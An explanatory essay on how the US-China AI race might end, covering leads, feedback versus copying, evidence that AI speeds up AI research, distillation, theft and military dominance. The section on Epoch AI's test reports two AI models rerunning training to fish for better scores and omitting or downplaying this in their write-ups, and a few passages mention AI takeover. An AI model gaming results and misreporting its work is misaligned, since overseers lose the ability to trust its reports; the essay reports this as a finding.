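# What It Would Mean for the AI Race to End

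## What the AI race is, and what would count as its end

The AI race is the competition between states, and between companies, to build and use more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals. The main states competing are the United States and China. Private companies do most of the building. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the leading American companies, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

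In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In July 2025 the Trump administration declared in *America's AI Action Plan* that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the New York Times in September (*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*) that Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. American firms also control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute (the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, used to build and run AI), and Chinese firms about ten percent, according to Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, in Foreign Affairs.

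Officials have said much less about when the race would be over. In Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, collected some of their statements. Vice President JD Vance wants American AI to remain the world's gold standard. David Sacks, then speaking as Trump's AI czar, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason for selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Neither statement identifies a point at which the United States would have won and could stop.

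### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, though researchers' definitions vary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each used their own definition, but most meant a system that performs valuable tasks at least as well as a person, across a wide range of work and with some autonomy.

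Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The word has recently become less clear in US government usage because in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" in everything they write (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). As a result, it now appears in the title of a White House technology competition for children. AI developers mostly still use it to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

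Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing machines, and the cycle could repeat until machines had left people far behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation, and that this was starting to happen across the industry.

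A lead is how far one developer is ahead, usually measured in months of progress. A developer six months behind has roughly what the leader had six months ago. This measure is convenient but leaves out a lot. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capability a country leads in, by how much and for how long. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, schools and hospitals. For Bauschard, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, which being one place higher on a leaderboard does not. A lead would matter, for example, if China could attack American infrastructure with a system that American defenders could neither detect nor counter.

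Two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom describe the most complete kind of victory. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to allow complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop, or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. A country could hold a decisive strategic advantage and never form a singleton.

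Govind Pimpale thought the threshold was too loose and proposed a narrower one in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Under this definition, an actor has the advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing its own development. For example, a germ that could kill 99 percent of humanity might be useful to a terrorist group, but it would give a democracy no advantage because no democracy would release it.

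### Race, contest and arms race

A race to a fixed goal ends when the first competitor reaches it. The Moon landing is the usual example, and the Action Plan says America must win in AI as it won the space race. A contest for relative position, such as the one among car makers, has no such goal. Competitors try to be ahead of one another, and the order can change every year. An arms race is a contest for relative position between states that fear each other, in which each side's new weapons give the other a reason to build more. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that talk of a race can itself trigger it.

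Most technologies are like cars, in that developing them first does not bring lasting dominance. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 was released. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, the balance of power did not shift, and every developed country now has electric light. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota matters as much today as the companies they founded. Computers followed the same pattern. The exceptions are a few military technologies, above all the atomic bomb. Alexander explains that the bomb is binary, because nobody can build a slightly worse nuclear weapon that destroys half a city, so a country without the bomb has only ordinary explosives. Stealth technology is gradual, so when the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies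 had planes that were somewhat less stealthy.

Alexander expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber in every case but one, so that falling two years behind would mean having slightly worse AI. The exception is a very fast takeoff, in which recursive self-improvement passes some threshold and a developer goes from slightly better than its rivals to incomparably better within days. The race has a finish line only in that case. Alexander adds that the developer would have no time to check that each new version still did what its makers wanted, so the only race that can be won is also the one most likely to kill the winner. The essay criticizes people who treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises its dangers, but as a contest for the world when someone proposes delay.

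Alexander doubted the feedback loop partly because compute was often the limiting resource, but Amodei now reports that a loop has begun. That does not establish a threshold, since everyone could progress faster without there being one, as in the stealth-bomber case. Even in the binary case, where the finish line is clear, the competition can resume after someone wins. The United States won the race to build the atomic bomb outright, but within a few years the Soviet Union had the bomb too.

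*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre's summary of their own article, describes five races between the United States and China from Washington's perspective. Only the race to innovate, which they equate with the race for AGI, has anything like a fixed goal, and they warn that getting there first may not prove decisive once other countries can obtain models nearly as good. The race to bring AI into armies and intelligence agencies is an arms race. The races to put AI to work across the economy and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards are contests for relative position. Sacks has said that in the supply race, 80 percent of the world on American technology would mean winning and 80 percent on Chinese technology would mean losing. The fifth is a race to the bottom, in which both countries cut corners on safety to keep up, and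 Kahl and Mitre want both to stop.

The list explains how officials can use one phrase for opposite policies. Selling chips to the Gulf helps win the race if the prize is market share, but if the prize is AGI, every exported chip might end up with a rival. The volume by Kreps and colleagues has no shared definition of the race either, and several chapters describe a competition for an AGI-enabled weapon without defining the weapon.

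### "Then what?"

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what the United States would do with millions of AGIs and a lead over China of one year, or at most two. In Gwern's scenario, everyone now knows that AGI is possible and knows a good deal about how to build it. China's leader, Xi Jinping, declares a national emergency, and Chinese developers start trying to copy, steal or reinvent it.

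Gwern considers what Washington could do if it built AGI first. It could hack the Chinese programmes on a massive scale, stopping short of nuclear war. It could lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could buy China off with a share or a licence. Or it could do nothing and have a year of economic growth above ten percent until the Chinese systems arrive. The aggressive options need a government willing to carry them out, and doing nothing lets China catch up. Gwern argues that asking the AGIs for a better idea is not a plan if the only options that would work are ones the government has already refused to take.

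The historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders had justified it as a race against Hitler but carried on after it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Their success guaranteed that the Soviet Union would want a bomb as well. The mathematician John von Neumann advocated striking Moscow at once, which Gwern concedes could in theory have preserved the American monopoly but says was never going to happen. The United States had several years in which to strike and did not. According to Pimpale, senior American officers advocated preventive war from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill.

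Advocates of racing can answer that a single year might bring decades of progress. In Alexander's fast takeoff, a country that is six months behind finds overnight that its rival has fusion power and starships. A leader that far ahead would have options that are not on Gwern's list. The strength of this answer depends on how fast takeoff is. Pimpale expects the current kind of AI to take months or years to get from human level to strong superintelligence, rather than the hours or weeks that earlier theorists imagined. In that time, several projects could be taking off together.

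They could also give a defensive answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. On this view, a year's lead is valuable simply because China does not have it. That is a coherent reason to be ahead this year, but it will be just as good a reason every year after, so it justifies racing without describing an end to the race.

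Gwern's question gives two tests for any proposed ending:

1. Can rivals still catch up?
2. If they can, what stops them from trying?

The first test is whether rivals still have the means to catch up. A rival can do so through its own research or through diffusion, the spread of a technology by copying, theft, purchase, publication or independent discovery, and it needs enough compute to use what it learns. A leader might deliberately close off those routes. Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep others from catching up, above all in the fields that mattered for its own security. It would have to keep doing so, because an ending has to last and a year in which nobody catches up is only a lead. The essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* requires one possible ending, a balance among several powers, to hold until at least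 the end of this century.

The second test is whether rivals are still willing to race. A rival may give up, for example, because it fears attack, has signed an agreement that others can enforce, or no longer thinks the prize is worth the money. After 1969 the Soviet Union could still have put people on the Moon, but it dropped the attempt, which ended the space race, or at least the race to the Moon. Arbel and Tokson see only brutal ways to win a military AI race permanently: conquer the rival, wreck its capacity for AI research and monitor it continually, or threaten it with annihilation until it submits forever. They are right that these are the ways to win, but a race can also end without a winner if all the rivals stop.

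Pimpale's clause about political will is also part of this second test. A threat will not stop anyone if everyone expects the leader never to carry it out. The American nuclear monopoly fails both tests, since the Soviet Union had the scientists and spies to catch up, and the United States was not prepared to do what would have stopped it.

### The candidate endings

Writers on the AI race propose several possible outcomes. One country might gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to dominate the others. One country's economy might grow so much faster than the others that, without any attack, they shrink to a small share of world output and can no longer compete. Several powers might deter one another, either through a secure second strike (nuclear forces that can still retaliate after an enemy attacks first) or through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each threatens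 to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. Governments might agree on a freeze, a binding limit that stops the development of more capable AI, or on pacing, which keeps development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Or the competition might continue, with leads growing and shrinking and no final state, as those who deny that there is a race expect.

Two disasters would also halt the race. In a loss of control, AI systems that nobody can correct take power from people, and no human competitor remains to catch up. A great war could wreck the data centres, the chip factories and the states that own them. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates that a global nuclear war would set civilisation back by decades or centuries, after which the survivors would probably face much the same choice. By the first test, such a war would be a long interruption rather than an end, because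 the rivals or their successors could still catch up.

The essay also estimates the probability of each outcome: about 17 percent for one dominant nation, 25 percent for a lasting balance, and 58 percent for the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. These figures assume a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for dominance, with a one-in-four chance of surviving the attempt, and a one-third chance that it tries for a balance, with a three-in-four chance of surviving that. All four inputs are personal judgments, so the results deserve no more weight than the inputs do. The structure is more useful than the numbers because it separates what the leading project attempts from what it achieves.

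### Companies and states

The corporate race and the national race overlap in their chips, engineers and models, but the prizes differ. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) describes a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' money. States want a military, technological and economic advantage, as Volz and Metz report of both Washington and Beijing. A company that falls behind can also leave the race in ways that a state cannot, by going bankrupt, selling itself to a rival or finding another business. A state still has its territory, its army and its reasons for fear, and it can keep paying for a programme that no investor would fund.

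So the corporate race could end while the national race sped up. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay widely read in Washington, predicted that the American government would to some extent nationalise AGI work and combine the laboratories' research, much as it had brought physicists together in the 1940s. American companies would then stop competing with one another so that America could compete harder with China. A company that beat all the others on the open market would be in a similar position, because its government could still regulate it or take it over. Pimpale notes that a secret drone swarm would be useful to an AI company only while the state did not know about it.

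A truce between companies would also fall short of a truce between countries. Amodei proposes common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress for companies in democracies. He lists coordination with authoritarian governments, whose compliance democratic governments would have trouble verifying, as a separate and harder step. The race between countries still limits the corporate truce, since, as Bauschard summarises the proposal, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei has a stake in this because, when the essay came out, Anthropic was winning the corporate race, in Karpf's judgment, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

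Companies have also found the national race useful in their race with each other. At a 2018 US Senate hearing on the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese firms. A company that can make this argument has little reason to want the national race to end, even if it would like to be rid of its competitors.

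The race could also end while commercial competition continued. If the United States and China agreed on a limit to the capability of AI models and enforced it, their race to build better ones would be over, but companies within the limit would still compete for customers on price, speed and reliability, as car makers do.

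## What makes a lead in AI grow or shrink

Whether rivals can still catch up depends on two opposing forces, feedback and diffusion. Feedback widens a lead because a developer with better AI can use it to build the next model, and so improves faster than its rivals. But followers can copy what the leader achieves, and this diffusion tends to shrink a wide lead because followers that are further behind have more to copy.

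One country or company can win permanently by its lead alone only if feedback widens the lead faster than copying narrows it. If copying keeps up, the leader stays ahead by a limited margin and the race continues until something else stops it.

### A simple model of the gap

One equation illustrates how the two forces combine:

dG/dt = d + (a − k)G

G is the gap between a leader and a follower. Its unit is a year of progress at the old pace, meaning the pace of AI before AI began to help with its own development. The other terms are these:

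- d is the leader's fixed advantage: the progress it gains on the follower each year however wide the gap is, for example because it owns more chips.
- a is the strength of feedback: the extra progress the leader makes each year, for every year of gap, because its AI is better at research than the follower's.
- k is the rate of copying: the share of the gap that the follower closes each year through diffusion.

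With the invented values d = 0.4, a = 0.5 and k = 1.0, feedback and copying together shrink the gap at a rate of half its size per year, while the fixed advantage adds 0.4 years to it annually. The two effects balance when the gap is 0.8 years. If a breakthrough doubles the gap to 1.6 years, the follower wins back half of the extra 0.8 years in about 17 months, and the gap keeps returning towards 0.8. If a is 1.2 instead, feedback adds more each year than copying removes, and the gap grows without limit.

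The table shows a few other cases. Each starts from a gap of 0.8 years, with d = 0.4.

| Feedback (a) | Copying (k) | Gap after one year | Gap after five years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | stays at 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | levels off at 4 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.6 | grows without limit |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.9 | grows without limit |

The lead runs away once a is larger than k. That can happen because AI gets better at research, or because copying gets harder while AI's research ability stays the same, as in the last row. A runaway lead can still grow slowly. In the third row, the lead is still less than six years after five years, and after one year it would be hard to tell apart from the lead in the second row, which eventually levels off. Alexander's overnight takeoff needs feedback far stronger than copying. With a = 3.0 and k = 1.0, the lead passes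 seven years within the first year.

The size of a steady gap also doesn't show how stable it is. With d at 0.4, a gap of 0.8 years could come from either weak feedback and slow copying (a = 0.5, k = 1.0) or strong feedback and fast copying (a = 2.5, k = 3.0). If the leader then slows copying by a fifth, the gap settles at 1.3 years in the weak case but grows without limit in the strong one.

The equation leaves out a lot, including changes in a and k over time. Feedback should strengthen as AI gets better at research, and weaken if good ideas become harder to find. The follower's AI speeds up the follower's research too, so a covers only the difference between the two speedups. If AI doubled the pace of both developers, a would be zero.

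### How much AI speeds up AI research

The leading companies now use AI throughout their research process, and specialists disagree about what this means. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Some observers take the companies' use of AI as evidence that fully automated research is on the way, perhaps with a rapid acceleration. Others see it as a mundane extension of the software that researchers already used.

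*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether AI can do AI research on its own, run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch picked a recent training technique called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and two AI models that had never seen the paper describing it. Each model got 3,000 hours of time on AI chips, no internet access, and the task of inventing a technique that would beat a strong existing one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human researchers' gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. The technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

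Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentions the repeats only in passing, and Sol's leaves them out. A company using such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would use up some of the time saved.

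The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they still fell short of the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models lacked both the ability to think of an idea and the skill to carry it out.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a comparable experiment without internet access. It also produced no fundamentally new method, since the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. These differences matter for the size of a because feedback widens a gap only if the better model is also the better researcher, as it was here at every stage.

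These tests measure AI working alone, but most AI research today combines people and AI, and the gains from that combination could be large even if no model invents anything. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol do the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, and OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout the development cycle. Anthropic reported in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. It also stressed that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not arrived but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

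Figures about how much work AI does can mislead, because speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole only so far. Thomas Kwa, a researcher who has studied Anthropic's figures, makes this point about coding. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, then even instant coding can at most double their output.

The strongest evidence of feedback comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and staff numbers. METR's main estimate, published on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March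 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

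The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and including other companies' models brought it down to 1.4. METR suggests this drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than others do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and messier real work may not have sped up as much. Readers also can't check much of the evidence themselves, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative.

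Even so, the result shifted the views of people who had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI research speed, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also argues that unreleased models rule out the view that progress kept its old pace apart from one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos. Outsiders could miss the speed-up because someone who looks only at released models can still defend that view.

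Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress has two conditions, summarised in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automation instead of compute or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rated the danger from the company's mid-July models as low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

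Google's account of its own research is harder to interpret. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components with people still involved. But on 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

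The two statements may both be true. AI can help scientists design, train and debug better models without much shortening the process from first idea to release. The sources also have different incentives. A safety report that finds no acceleration avoids prompting demands for new safeguards, while an executive explaining a run of releases has good reason to credit the technology. If Google's October finding holds, Anthropic's doubling is not yet industry-wide, as Amodei suggested in September, and the size of the feedback differs considerably between two companies near the front.

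### Whether a shortage of compute blocks the feedback

A developer that could buy no more chips could still find better algorithms. These would let it run more AI researchers on the same chips, who could then find even better algorithms. Such a software-only acceleration could be very fast because it doesn't require building new factories or power stations.

The objection is that researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and this takes chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI laboratories already use most of their compute for experiments. A million extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

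How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can substitute for extra experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times faster, and a hundred times the labour makes it about 12.6 times faster. The shortage of chips takes away most of the benefit, but extra labour never stops helping. If experiments are instead a strict bottleneck, like the non-coding work in Kwa's example, then past some point even a hundred times as many researchers would not speed up progress further.

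Even in the more generous case, the loop may fade. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which under the formula speeds up research by 2^0.55, or about 46 percent. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so later doublings take more research. Progress keeps accelerating if the next doubling takes less than 46 percent more research than the last one, and slows down if it takes more. The dispute is therefore about the 0.55 and the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and a modest error in either can reverse the answer.

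Tadepalli argues that additional compute for experiments explains part of the acceleration that has already happened at Anthropic. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more of this compute, since ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Counting it cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half. This does not directly contradict METR, because Tadepalli is counting compute for research, and METR ruled out faster growth in compute for training models.

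METR's figures allow a crude estimate of *a*. In the year it sped up, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at its old pace, a gain of 0.9 years. If AI caused 80 percent of that gain, it was worth about 0.7 years. A follower whose AI was only as good as Anthropic's a year earlier would have been 1.9 years behind at the old pace and would have had little of that boost. Dividing 0.7 by 1.9 puts *a* at roughly 0.4, or less than 0.25 on Tadepalli's reading. Both are well below the copying rate of 1.0 in the table, but that rate is invented, and a straight-line estimate would miss feedback that grows stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

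According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence on the dispute, but the public cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In Epoch AI's test of invention, Sol and Fable 5 found little despite having thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, so more chips alone would probably not have been enough. Better models may eventually be limited by how many experiments they can run.

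A compute shortage would not necessarily help followers, either. It would weaken the leader's feedback, but it would hurt a follower with a tenth of the chips more. The lead would then depend more on the leader's fixed advantage, d, and on how much additional compute speeds up research.

### How followers copy

Followers have far less compute than leaders. According to an Epoch AI analysis, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI also points out that copying closes a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both adopt the same technique, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

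Published methods and hired staff often fail this condition. Ideas do spread between laboratories. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering), several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less training compute. Part of what they learned from o1 was that such a model could be built.

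But leaders read papers too, and they can copy a follower's open model more easily than the follower can copy theirs. Staff also move in both directions. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. A follower that learned a rival's recipe on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

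#### Distillation

Distillation helps followers more than leaders. The follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which cost far less than the research that made them possible. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

Distilling a model, which means training another model on its outputs, does not take much data. About four billion tokens (the fragments of words that models process) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected a hundred billion from Claude. The copy also keeps much of the original's ability if it is not much smaller. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while a copy of similar size scored 62.1 percent and a copy about a fifth of the size scored 49.1 percent. On a mathematics test, the similar-sized copy came within three points of R1.

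Test scores probably overstate how capable distilled copies are, since the copies tend to do well on the skills they were trained for and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from larger ones, often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. Learning to reason across many kinds of task also takes large-scale trial and error, which the follower has to organise and pay for itself. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. In the model, distillation raises k but can never make G negative, because a follower that learns from the leader's answers has nothing left to learn from them once it has caught up.

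#### Theft and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they fit on ordinary storage. A thief who copies the file has the finished model without repeating the training. The thief still needs enough chips to run it, and does not automatically get the data, code and know-how needed to build the next version.

Theft differs from the steady copying that k represents because it cuts the gap to almost nothing in a day, after which the gap starts to open again. In the table's third row, where the lead runs away, the leader would need about 20 months to get back to a lead of 0.8 years after a theft that reset the gap to zero. One theft delays a runaway, and repeated thefts could prevent it for as long as they continued. It is hard to know from outside how often theft happens, because a victim may not notice or may prefer to keep quiet.

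Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with the hardware run the models, adapt them and study how they work. No one with that hardware needs to be further behind the leader than the best open-weight model is. That gap depends on what a few companies choose to release, and their policies change. Baidu, a Chinese search company, had been committed to closed models but published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with open ones. Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases. Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, was preparing a closed one by spring 2026, while promising open versions eventually.

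### How far behind the followers are

All this copying has kept the lag roughly constant. Epoch AI found in April that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by a near-constant interval on its capabilities index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. That is close to the six-month lead that Western experts estimate American models have over Chinese ones, as expected, since many open-weight developers are Chinese.

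Leads among the American companies are shorter. In the same October report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Google had not been that close to the front since February. These companies have comparable compute, so d is small between them, and none has pulled away from the others by using its own AI.

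This is good evidence that copying has kept up so far, but the capability gap can widen even if the lag in months stays constant. If the frontier moves at 1.4 times its old pace, a follower six and a half months behind lacks about nine months of progress at the old pace. At 1.9 times, it lacks about a year. The lag also compares only released models. If the leaders use much better models internally, the gap in models available for research is wider than public scores show.

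Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may actually be widening. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, because of American export controls and because it is hard for China to expand chip production quickly. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and China may eventually make enough of its own. Seven months before the METR assessment, Epoch AI also expected that leading companies would soon be able to run more and better AI researchers than their rivals, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed fixed.

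### Secrecy when AI does the research

A leader can also extend its lead by making itself harder to copy, and automating research may make that easier. Human researchers spread what they know when they talk to friends at other companies, publish papers to build their reputations and change jobs, which AI systems doing research do not do. If AI did nearly all the research, only a few dozen people would need to understand how the newest model worked, and a company could watch them much more closely than it could watch several thousand. It could also keep its best model for its own research, so that nobody outside could distil it.

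Companies already give up some openness to protect research secrets. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Fable 5's failure to match SDPO, even with access to the paper, suggests that some know-how may also be harder to copy than it looks. In the model, secrecy lowers k while automation raises a, and both effects could push a lead over the threshold.

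There are good reasons to doubt that secrecy would improve so much. If a company's researchers are AIs, its whole research staff is stored in a few files, and a thief who stole them would get the knowledge of the whole staff rather than of one employee. Even a small group of people with access could include a spy. Followers' AI would also improve, making it easier for them to work out a method from a few hints, or just from knowing that it exists.

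Keeping the best model private is also expensive, because companies pay for chips partly by selling access to their models. Any customer could use that access for distillation. A company with rich investors or government backing could forgo the sales for a while. A company that depends on customers would have to release a model good enough to keep them, and its rivals could train on the model's answers.

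## One country gains overwhelming military power

If AI helps one country improve its AI faster than rivals can copy the advances, that country's AI will pull further and further ahead. But its rivals will still have their armies, chip factories and nuclear weapons, and can keep building AI. The lead ends the race by force only if it gives the leader the power to make them stop.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the belief that this will happen the dominance doctrine. Two of the four work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so they describe the doctrine as critics. The argument has four steps:

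1. The leader's AI takes over AI research, and the lead becomes too large for anyone to close.
2. The leader sets its AI to weapons research and gets decades ahead of its rivals' armed forces.
3. The new weapons can disarm any rival, even one with nuclear weapons, at little cost to the leader.
4. The leader uses that ability, or threatens to, and shuts down every other advanced AI programme for good.

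Copying has kept up so far, so the first step has not happened. Even if it does, each of the others can fail separately.

Bostrom calls this outcome a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence*, he asked whether one project could complete its takeoff before the next one began, in which case it might be able to dictate the future. One project would probably be alone at the front if takeoff lasted days, but probably not if it lasted decades. Bostrom's threshold, complete world domination, is hard to measure in advance. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* instead gives a military test, under which a state has the advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

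The doctrine's best-known advocates hope it would work without any fighting. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants democracies to build so large a lead that China can see it will lose. Washington would then offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which Amadori and colleagues quote, describes democracies turning better AI into a durable advantage. Amodei calls the optimistic result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States without a comparable rival.

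The events of 1991 are an awkward model for overwhelming military power. Nobody disarmed the Soviet Union when it collapsed, and Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Even so, Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on what Russia cares about most. Within a generation, China had also become the rival that Amodei now worries about.

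### From better AI to better weapons

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, and at least as many soldiers, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition. Attackers normally want three to five times the defender's numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

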